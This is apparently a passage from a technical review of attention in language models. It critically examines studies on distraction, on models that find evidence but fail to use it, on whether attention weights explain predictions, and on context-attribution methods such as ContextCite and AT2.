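| LLaMA-3.2-1B | None significant | Not reported |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Harm, from only two runs | −5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gains at 10 to 30 tokens, losses at 40 to 90 | +2.82 and −1.53 |

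The gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. They also found that inserting commas at clause boundaries reduced prediction errors. They suggest that function words matter because of the information they hold.

The experiment does not test whether attention to the evidence matters, because it raises the weight on function words, which are rarely the evidence. This lowers the weight on all other tokens. If function words hold 30 percent of a head's weight, a bias of 2 cuts the weight on every other token to about a third of its original value. If answer attention matters, this should have no effect or cause harm. The bias was applied to every head, but DySCO also biases every head, and it helped. The choice of tokens is therefore a more likely reason for the null result than the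 choice of heads.

It is also unclear how far the bias moved attention. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only for tokens five places back, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Even at five places, the result is puzzling. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 before renormalising, but attention rose by only 16 to 24 percent. In a single head, that would mean function words already held about four fifths of the weight. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is also the average attention to any token five places back, so the check may have included tokens without a bias.

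The results also may not show whether the models' predictions changed. They are given in percentage points of "degradation", and the paper's only formula for degradation describes how average attention falls with distance. If the results use this formula, they show only how one attention pattern affected another.

Dangal and Shakya also conclude that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict retrieval across models. In their retrieval test, the model has to rank the right name above three distractors, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

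| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Success at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The table gives no support for the claim that decay and retrieval are unrelated. Among the three models, the less a model's attention fell, the better it did. OPT-1.3B's lead over LLaMA-3.2-1B is what we would expect if decay harmed retrieval, though the paper presents it as the opposite of what the decay rate predicts. Three models are still far too few to establish a relationship, and GPT-2 is also about a tenth of the size of the others.

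Changes within each model support that claim better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, success rose from 35.5 to 58.5 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 36 to 84 percent in OPT-1.3B, although average attention fell. But the distance between the facts changed too, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

### Forced attention patterns

An intervention can fail because it puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Suppose a head normally puts 0.05 of its attention weight on the evidence and the rest on a sink with a value near zero. If an experimenter forces 0.80 onto the evidence, the head's output becomes about 16 times as large. Later layers learned to work with the smaller output and may handle the larger one badly.

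Several experiments show signs of this:

- Hsieh and colleagues changed only the last 16 of 32 layers because changing earlier ones could make the output unstable.
- When Zhu and colleagues applied their strongest setting to 600 heads, accuracy fell below the level without any intervention.
- Qwen3-8B scored 16.1 on MRCR at 128,000 tokens without DySCO and 19.6 with a multiplier of 2.5, but only 18.1 with a multiplier of 3.5.

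The effect of changing attention also depends on which tokens lose it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically held 80 percent of a head's attention. Steering that moved attention away from those tokens made models worse at ordinary tasks.

Changing attention disrupts a model's output less than some alternatives do. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that strong edits to a model's internal representations made its text repetitive or nonsensical, while raising attention to an instruction mostly kept the text fluent. This makes sense because new attention weights only change how existing values are mixed. But some attention methods made the replies less relevant, so fluent text doesn't prove that an intervention was harmless.

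If forcing an attention pattern makes a model less accurate, the result is therefore hard to interpret, as in the dispute over masked filler. A gain in accuracy is better evidence, because random disturbances seldom make a model more accurate. The evidence is stronger if the same change doesn't help when applied to random heads or other tokens.

### The surviving causal claim

The results support the claim that, in some open models, increasing attention to the evidence in the heads that retrieve it makes a correct answer more likely, and reducing it makes a correct answer less likely. The experiment on 20 documents supports both effects directly, and the position correction supports them with a different method and different models. The results don't show that attention noise is harmful on its own, or that attention averaged over all heads affects the answer.

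It also leaves open how many ordinary errors come from lost attention. A researcher could test this by taking the trials in which a distractor lowered answer attention and restoring each retrieval head to the weight it had without the distractor. If the probability of the right answer then fully recovered, lost attention would explain the errors. If it recovered only halfway, the rest of the drop would have to come from something else, such as a badly encoded question or the distractor's effect on other heads.

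## Can a model attend to the answer and still get it wrong?

Models often attend strongly to the right passage and still answer wrongly. They can also answer correctly with almost no attention on the evidence.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High answer attention | The model finds the evidence and uses it | The model finds the evidence but fails to use it |
| Low answer attention | The information arrives by another route, or the model already knew it | The model fails to find the evidence |

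A model fails to find the evidence when too little information from it reaches the reading position, and fails to use the evidence when that information arrives but the model gives a different answer.

### High attention with a wrong answer

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, compared attention in open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families when they answered correctly and incorrectly. They gave each model a passage and a question, and recorded the attention weights as it produced the first token of its answer. For each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads and compared the weight per token on the evidence with that on the rest of the passage. In the deeper layers, the evidence got much more weight per token, even when the answer was wrong.

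They show the split between right and wrong answers only in a figure, but another of their results gives a rough minimum. In the later half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, evidence sentences from HotpotQA outranked other sentences 91.6 percent of the time. The model answered 58.9 percent of the questions correctly. Even if the ranking was perfect on all of those, it must have been right about 79 percent of the time on the questions the model got wrong. (This assumes that the 91.6 percent is an average over questions.)

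However, a sentence can rank first and still hold only a small share of the total attention weight, so dilution could cause some of these errors.

The researchers then put markers around the sentences with the most attention and asked the question again. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 58.9 to 68.5 percent, compared with 60.7 percent when they marked the whole passage. The model had evidently attended to text that it could have used better. Still, the markers removed only about a quarter of the errors. Across six models and four datasets, the paper reports gains of 5.0 to 11.7 percent.

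Two of the paper's examples suggest how a model can fail after finding the right text. In one, the question is which team the footballer Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup final. According to the passage, he came on as a late substitute when Bayern lost the final to FC Porto, but the model answered FC Porto. Attention to this sentence counts as answer attention, even though the sentence contains both the right answer and the wrong one. Counting only the word "Bayern" as evidence would avoid this problem.

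Another question asks which of two magazines came first. The passage dates *Home Monthly* to the late 19th century and *Mirabella* to 1989, but the model answered *Mirabella*. A model has to find both dates and then compare them. Its attention to the dates can't show whether it compared them correctly.

*SelfElicit* also added distracting Wikipedia text to passages, making them about 15 times as long. Accuracy fell, although the method reportedly still marked mostly relevant sentences. The paper has a placeholder, "TK%", where it should give the share of marked text that came from the distractors. If that claim holds, it would be good evidence that distractors can interfere with a model's use of relevant text it has found.

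### The same pattern in images

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens alongside the text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in these models, using images in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. In the deeper layers, patches inside the boxes got more attention than those outside, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The paper has the same lead author as *SelfElicit*, so it is not an independent replication.

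The errors included refusing to answer, describing things that weren't in the image and giving only part of the answer. In one case the model connected the brand name Logitech with the words "nano receiver". The researchers suggest that the two often occur together in training text and that this association overrode the image.

Attention identified the evidence less reliably than it had in text. In the six models with results by layer, patches with evidence outranked other patches 66 to 80 percent of the time in the later half of the layers and 51 to 73 percent in the earlier half.

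The researchers also darkened the parts of each image that received little attention, which raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models. Because of a software problem, they used attention from a Qwen model for the four LLaVA and InternVL models, so the gains in those four can't show that the models themselves had found the evidence. The Qwen and Gemma models gained 5.5 points on average, so the result doesn't depend on using another model's attention.

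### Recovering the right value from a wrong answer

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked for the right answer inside the model instead of measuring attention. Their prompts set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", then asked for KEY1. The filler text in between repeated the wrong word 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20 percent of 800 trials correctly. In 64 percent of its errors it gave another word from a list of about 50 candidates, and in the rest its answer was not on the list.

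The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right word from the model's internal representation at the reading position. They trained it on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. In a second task, the prompt assigned several values in turn to a single key, and the model had to return the first. The table shows how often the probe recovered the right word when the model chose a wrong candidate.

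| Task | 256 filler tokens | 512 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 73.9% | 39.0% |
| One key with several values | 35.4% | 12.4% |

Guessing would succeed about 2 percent of the time, so the right word could often be recovered even when the model answered wrongly. But 74 percent is the highest of the four figures, and it excludes errors where the model gave no candidate at all. When those are included, the right word was recovered in about 47 percent of errors in that condition.

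Karim and colleagues conclude that the model has the answer but doesn't use it. However, they don't report attention weights, and a probe can detect even a faint trace of the answer. Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its weight on the answer, "apple", and 0.6 on a distractor, "banana". Both words reach the reading position, so a probe could learn to recover "apple" even though "banana" is much stronger. Someone who saw only the probe's result might infer that the model failed to use the evidence, when the attention weights would suggest a failure to find it.

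Another of their experiments suggests that attention caused some of the error. They took a run in which the model failed and replaced the output of one component with its output from a successful run with random filler. Replacing the output of the most effective late attention layer recovered 18 percent of the right word's lost advantage over the wrong one in Qwen, 23 percent in Llama and 36 percent in Gemma. If attention had delivered the right word equally well in both runs, the replacement would have made no difference.

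The paper also attributes the error to the late feedforward layers, because replacing their outputs with those from successful runs often made the wrong word more likely. But this means that the layers' outputs in the failing run favoured the right word more than the replacements did, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This result doesn't show whether Qwen had failed to find the evidence or to use it, because repetition could make both easier.

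### Early and late layers can disagree

The choice of layers can reverse the apparent relationship between attention and errors. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that contain a false claim, such as "Tesla launched the Model S in 2008" (it was 2012). Models usually corrected the claim when it came alone, but often accepted it when the request also specified a task and a format, such as a literature review in LaTeX. Across eight models, this happened for 19 to 90 percent of the claims that the model had corrected in isolation.

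The researchers compared attention in 134 such pairs of prompts for Qwen3.5-9B. They measured the attention weight per token from the last token of the prompt to the false claim, relative to uniform attention. In layers 3 to 11, the claim got about 0.6 times as much attention when the model accepted it as when the model corrected it. In layers 19 to 27, it got 2 to 2.3 times as much. Errors would therefore appear linked to too little or too much attention to the claim, depending on which layers were measured.

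Part of this reversal may come from the normalisation. Suppose the claim is 25 tokens long, the prompt has 35 tokens without the task instructions and 80 with them, and the claim gets 0.30 of the total weight in both. Relative to uniform attention, each of its tokens then gets

$$\frac{0.30/25}{1/35} = 0.42 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.30/25}{1/80} = 0.96.$$

The second figure is 2.3 times the first, although the total weight on the claim is the same. With these made-up lengths, the reported ratios would convert as follows.

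| Layers | Ratio relative to uniform attention | Ratio of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 11 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 19 to 27 | 2 to 2.3 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

In this example, the accepted claims get much less total weight in the early layers and about the same in the late ones. The results still differ between early and late layers, but extra attention in the late layers no longer appears to go with errors.

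Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects the error even when it accepts the claim, because its surprisal on the claim's words had a correlation of 0.96 between the two conditions. But some sentences are harder to predict than others, so true claims might give a similar correlation. Their steering experiment is more convincing. Adding a fixed vector to the model's representation at layer 11, without changing the prompt, raised the share of corrected claims from 0 to 58.2 percent, so the model could evidently correct many of the claims it had accepted.

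### Low attention with a right answer

Evidence can reach the reading position indirectly, through a later token. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in multiple-choice questions in *Listening to the Wise Few*. They looked for heads whose query at the end of the prompt best matched the key of the right option. In most experiments, they took each option's key from the line break after it rather than from its words, because the line break usually worked best.

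The line break has no meaning of its own, so it must carry the meaning of the option before it. A researcher who counted only attention to the option's words would miss this route, but could detect it by separately counting attention to the punctuation or line break after the evidence.

The experiment also shows that heads can point to the right option when the model answers wrongly. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, a single head was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's output. But the prompts contained no instructions, so some of the model's errors may have come from not following the format. The comparison leaves out information about token positions, so it doesn't give the head's actual attention weights.

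The model may also know the answer from training. This could explain why the model tested by Zhu and colleagues answered more than a quarter of their questions correctly when given only irrelevant documents. Asking each question without the evidence shows which ones the model can answer anyway. Using invented facts, such as the river's code, largely avoids the problem.

### Reading a distractor to reject it

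A model can attend strongly to a distractor without being misled by it. To find the river's code, a model may have to read the sentence about the lake closely enough to tell that it isn't about the river. Similarly, the model attended more to the false claims in the early layers when it went on to correct them. Lee and colleagues found more attention to distractors on average when answers were wrong, but an average can't show whether a particular distractor misled the model.

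A model's answer also depends on what the model does with the text it attends to. A head can attend to a wrong answer and make it less likely, so removing that attention would do harm. Karim and colleagues found a head in Gemma-2-2b-it that seems to suppress wrong values that appear late in the prompt. Removing the head made the wrong value more likely relative to the right one. They don't report where this head attends, so it is only a possible example.

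### Reading positions in long drafts

Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer, so attention to a distractor may help at one point and hurt at another. Suppose a model writes in its draft that 7350 is the lake's code, that the question is about the river, and that the river's code is 4821. It attends strongly to the distractor just before it writes 7350, as it should. But just before the final answer, it may attend only to the "4821" in its own draft, so answer attention to the original sentence is close to zero even though the model found and used the evidence correctly.

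There is evidence that models read their drafts this way. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that answer tokens in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek R1 consistently attend to the written reasoning, and that small changes to the models' internal representations of that reasoning could change the answer.

The model can also attend to relevant facts while writing the draft but leave them out. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) found that this often happens, and its method uses the model's attention to retrieve those facts.

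Measuring attention at a single position is therefore not enough for a reasoning model. It would be better to measure attention to the original context just before each important value in the draft, and attention to both the draft and the context just before the final answer. If the model copies 9064 from a rival statement into its draft, the first measurement can show where the mistake began, whereas at the final answer the model may be copying the mistake from its own draft.

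Attention has to be measured before the model gives its answer, because the answer can change the attention. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) forced models to continue the same questions with either a right or a wrong token, then measured attention from that token. The words that determined the right answer got 60 to 65 percent of the attention after a right token and 42 to 46 percent after a wrong one. Since Marín chose the token, low attention could not have caused the wrong answer.

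### How many errors are failures to use the evidence?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate of how often this happens in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked two vision-language models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images, then used probes to check whether the models' internal representations contained the right answer. They estimate that the right answer was present but unused in 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Their lower bounds, which allow for mistakes by the probes, are 77.5 and 61.0 percent.

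These figures include failures to find the evidence as well as failures to use it. The probe for colour, material and shape reads the image patches, which come before the question. It can detect red in the patches showing a traffic light even if that information never reached the reading position. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object, the model corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probes had found the answer and 12 percent of the others. At least some of the errors therefore seem to involve too little attention. The remaining errors could be failures to use the evidence, or the increase may have been too weak to correct them.

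In the same study, a classifier based on attention distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, with AUROC scores of 100 and 96 for the two models. It was much worse at identifying the object's colour, material or shape, with scores between 67 and 83.

Answer attention can therefore detect a failure to find the evidence, if the researcher has checked for other routes to it. It misses errors such as picking the wrong team from the right sentence, comparing two dates incorrectly or going along with a claim the model could have corrected.

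A model that fails to use the evidence isn't always distracted, since it may also fail without the irrelevant text. But if it fails only when the irrelevant text is present, and its answer attention stays high, the text has probably interfered with a later step. Answer attention would not detect this kind of distraction.

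## Are attention weights explanations?

Attention weights are at best part of an explanation. They show how a head mixed the tokens' values, but not how much each value mattered for the answer or why the head attended to those tokens. Researchers argued over this in 2019 using models much smaller than today's, and their disagreement was partly about what counts as an explanation.

### The 2019 dispute

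The dispute was mainly about text classifiers, such as models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network processed the words in order and produced a vector for each one. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, which the model used to choose a label. Researchers often highlighted the words with the most attention weight as the reasons for the label.

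Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights are faithful explanations, meaning that they show why the model made its prediction. They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and they expected different weights to produce different predictions.

One of the other measures was leave-one-out, which removes a word and records how much the output changes. Another was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

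| Task | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent | Attention and gradients, recurrent | Attention and gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia, from hospital records | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

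A τ of 0.30 means that attention and leave-one-out agree on which of two words matters more about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the hockey and baseball posts, the rate is only 53 to 57 percent.

But Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so it can be low even when attention ranks the important words highest. The average IMDB review has 179 words. Suppose only ten of them matter, attention ranks those ten above the rest, and the rankings are otherwise unrelated. Then τ would be only about 0.11, because 89 percent of the pairs consist of two unimportant words.

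Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but replied that leave-one-out and gradients generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, even though irrelevant words should have affected that comparison too. This only partly answers the problem, because both methods measure how sensitive the output is to a word and so may also agree on the order of the unimportant words. Attention agreed much better with both methods in the simpler model, which is stronger evidence that the recurrent network was part of the problem. A recurrent network mixes information between words, so a weight on one word's vector may reflect information from another.

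Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times to test whether the prediction would change. The output often barely changed. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights ranked the attention layer's inputs by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had mixed the words. In classifiers that chose among five or ten labels, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed.

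In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the most weight changed the label in only about 9 to 14 percent of texts. This may partly be because several sentences supported the same label. Serrano and Smith then removed items until the label changed, either in order of weight or in order of gradient. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. All 16 models mixed information between neighbouring words or across the text before the attention layer. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

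Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for every text, without changing the part of the model that computes the weights. A binary classifier reduces a review to one number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

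They ran four tests on recurrent binary classifiers:

- **Equal weights.** On news articles, replacing attention with equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such tasks can't settle the dispute, since the model hardly needs attention.
- **Retraining.** They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
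- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending differently. On IMDB, one adversary attended very differently and still had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On diabetes records, a similar change in attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights to a simpler model that could not combine information from neighbouring words.

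The last test had the most interesting results. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

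The original weights were evidently not arbitrary, since they helped another model find informative words. But this doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words, because the IMDB adversary classified reviews just as well even though its attention weights helped the other model less than equal weights did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights are explanations depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it describes how the model actually produced the prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that people who want faithful importance scores for the input should use methods designed to produce them, such as computing gradients or removing parts of the input, instead of attention.

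### Which tests work on language models?

Some of these tests work on today's language models, but others depend on having one attention layer and a few labels.

| Test | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Compare attention with the effect of removing text | Works if the researcher measures the change in the response's probability |
| Shuffle or replace the weights | Changing one head may do nothing because others compensate; changing all of them may disrupt the model |
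| Remove items until the decision changes | Too coarse, because almost any removal may change the next token |
| Retrain the model or train an adversary | Possible, but very expensive for a large model |
| Give the weights to another model as a guide | Works, but tests whether the weights are useful, not whether they are faithful |

Serrano and Smith warned that decision changes would be a poor measure for language models. Replacing attention weights is more informative when the researcher changes only the heads that retrieve the evidence and includes random heads as a control, as Zhu and colleagues did. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* extends the 2019 dispute to language models, but its experiments changed attention to function words rather than to the evidence.

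The concern about mixing applies even more strongly to language models, because most have dozens of attention layers and each layer can move information between tokens.

### Small weights on large vectors

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, so the vector's length matters as much as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They wrote a head's output as

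$$o = \sum_j a_j\, f(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the representation of token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector after the head's output transformation. They proposed measuring the length of $a_j f(x_j)$ instead of $a_j$ alone.

| Token | Weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Token A gets six times as much weight as token B, but B contributes about eight times as much to the output as A does. In BERT, an earlier transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues found that special separator tokens received large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short. Attention sinks in language models follow the same pattern.

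Length still doesn't show what a contribution does. A long vector may have no effect on the choice between 4821 and 9064, and two long vectors can cancel each other. A researcher can measure the direct effect on that choice with

$$c_j = a_j\, f(x_j) \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the vectors the model uses to score the two answers as the next token. A positive $c_j$ favours the right answer and a negative one favours the wrong answer. This distinguishes attention to the evidence from attention to a rival statement, but it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

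### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. The three-token example from the start shows how this can happen.

| Token | Value | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| code | 3 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 4821 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| is | 0 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
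| **Output** | | **7.42** | **7.42** |

Later layers receive the same number in both cases, but someone reading the weights would think "code" was more important than "is" in one case and less important in the other.

Real values are vectors, which makes the output harder to match, but long contexts provide many more weights to adjust. Suppose there are $n$ tokens and each value has $d$ numbers. A change $\delta_j$ in the weights leaves the output the same if

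$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

The first condition gives $d$ equations and the second gives one more. If $n$ is greater than $d+1$, there are at least $n-d-1$ independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. With 4,000 tokens and 128 numbers per value, there are at least 3,871 such directions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive.

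Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and calling the remainder "effective attention". Effective attention can be negative, though, so summing it causes some of the same problems as summing differential attention.

Even with this result, the value vectors limit how much a weight can change without changing the head's output. If the context states the river's code twice and both copies have the same value vector, weight can move freely between them. But if the evidence has a value vector unlike all the others, the head usually can't move much weight away from it without changing the output. The result is therefore less of a problem for interpreting a large total weight on distinctive evidence than for interpreting small differences in weight among thousands of tokens.

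The researcher can still compute the actual weights from the queries and keys. The result rules out the assumption that every difference in weights affects the model's output.

### Information that has already moved

In the deeper layers, a token's representation also holds information from other tokens. For example, the representation of "river" in the question can hold a code copied from another token. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to trace how such information moves.

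Rollout first averages the heads in each layer into one grid of weights, $A^{(l)}$. Each layer also keeps a token's existing representation and adds the attention output to it. Rollout assumes that the two parts count equally, then multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right),$$

where $I$ is the grid in which every token attends only to itself. Suppose "river" puts 0.8 of its weight on 4821 in the first layer, and the last token puts 0.6 on "river" in the second. If the last token never attends to 4821 directly, its answer attention is zero, but rollout gives the code $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.12$.

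Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with both removal tests and gradients. Rollout still leaves out the size and direction of the value vectors and everything the feedforward layers do. Averaging the heads also hides the few heads that retrieve the evidence.

Attention sinks create a further problem for rollout in current language models. The first token can attend only to itself, so rollout never moves weight away from it. If every other token put an average of 0.3 of its weight on the first token in each of 32 layers, rollout would assign more than 99 percent of the total to the first token. A researcher would have to deal with the sink before multiplying the layers' attention matrices.

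### Why a head attends to the evidence

Even a complete record of where information moved would not show why a head attended to a token. This matters for distraction because two heads can put the same weight on the evidence for different reasons. In this made-up example, two heads compare the question about the river with the sentences about the river and the lake.

| Source of the attention score | Head A, river | Head A, lake | Head B, river | Head B, lake |
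|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic as the question | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks like a secret code | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Both heads give the river's code a score of 6, so they could have identical answer attention when the surrounding text is neutral filler. Adding the sentence about the lake would barely affect head A, which gives the river's code 55 times as much weight as the lake's. Head B gives it only 2.7 times as much, so it would be much easier to distract.

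Anthropic researchers published a way to split real attention scores like this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They first approximate each token's representation as a sum of features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, it then splits into a term for every pair of features:

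$$s_j \approx \sum_p \sum_r f_p\, g_{j,r}\, M_{p,r},$$

where $f_p$ is the strength of feature $p$ at the reading position, $g_{j,r}$ is the strength of feature $r$ at token $j$, and $M_{p,r}$ measures how strongly the head matches the two. In one multiple-choice example, a head attended to the right option partly because features for needing an answer matched features that marked an option as correct.

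This comes closer to an explanation than any sum of attention weights, but it takes much more work. Researchers have to train a large set of features for the model, and those features only approximate its representations. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, a single attention score has 10,000 terms. Researchers then have to work out what the important features mean and where they came from. So far this is practical for studying individual prompts in detail, but not for measuring distraction in thousands of them.

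### Removing text

A more direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to remove it and see whether the response becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that does this for many sentences at once:

1. Remove each sentence with a probability of one half, and measure the probability of the original response without those sentences.
2. Repeat this with at least 32 random selections.
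3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the response's probability, on a logarithmic odds scale, from which sentences are present.

Each sentence's coefficient is its score. The fit favours solutions in which most scores are zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example with 98 sentences, 32 selections were enough to identify the two that mattered, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

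Removing several sentences at once also helps when the context repeats a fact. If either of two sentences is enough for the right answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other. With random selections, the answer is always available when the first sentence is present and half the time when it is absent. The difference gives each sentence a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each would also get 0.5 if the answer required both, so we can't tell from the scores whether a sentence is redundant or necessary.

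Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested plain attention, averaged over all heads and layers. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The averages in the 2019 classifiers varied similarly between tasks. Good agreement on one model or task is therefore not a reason to trust plain attention on another.

Removal also has weaknesses. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out that a passage can score near zero because the model has already learned the fact it contains. They ranked passages by importance before and after a model learned some of the relevant material in training. For Llama-3-8B, the rankings from four methods had an agreement of only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

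If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a score near zero correctly shows that the answer didn't depend on the passage. The score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer.

The other drawback is the extra compute. ContextCite needs at least 32 extra passes through the model for every response. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the compute needed for leave-one-out, including reusing earlier computations, testing groups of passages before individual ones, and running the tests on a substitute model.

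### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights can replace most of these removals if a researcher first learns which heads to use. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head a coefficient $\theta_h$ and score a piece of text $S$ by

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_h \theta_h \sum_{j \in S} \bar{a}^{h}_j,$$

where $\bar{a}^{h}_j$ is head $h$'s weight on token $j$, averaged over the tokens of the response. If all coefficients are equal, this is plain averaged attention. Their method, AT2, instead learns coefficients that make the scores predict what happens when random parts of the context are hidden.

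In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a football player's shortest field goal in a match report. The head with the highest coefficient attended to the distances of the three field goals (27, 21 and 25 yards). The head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to apparently unrelated text.

AT2 performed about as well as a version of ContextCite that used many removals for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again performed poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. The attention weights evidently contained the information needed to predict the effects of removal, but averaging over the heads lost much of it.

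Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of one pass. AT2 therefore uses less total compute than ContextCite after about 2,000 responses, if ContextCite uses 32 passes for each.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to models that choose from a fixed set of answers without writing any text. It trained a linear formula to predict leave-one-out scores from attention weights. The paper tested the formula on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence. Jevidence added 2 to 7 percent to the running time of the Gemma-based models. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 removals took 68 to 88 times as long.

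Jevidence also ranked a marked passage first more often than leave-one-out did in 20 of 24 models, although its training targets came from leave-one-out. The two methods did about equally well when removing one passage could substantially change the model's prediction, but Jevidence did better when the context repeated the evidence or the model could answer without it.

Its largest improvement over AT2 came from also measuring attention at the positions just before the last token of the prompt. This is further evidence that measuring attention at only one position can miss useful information.

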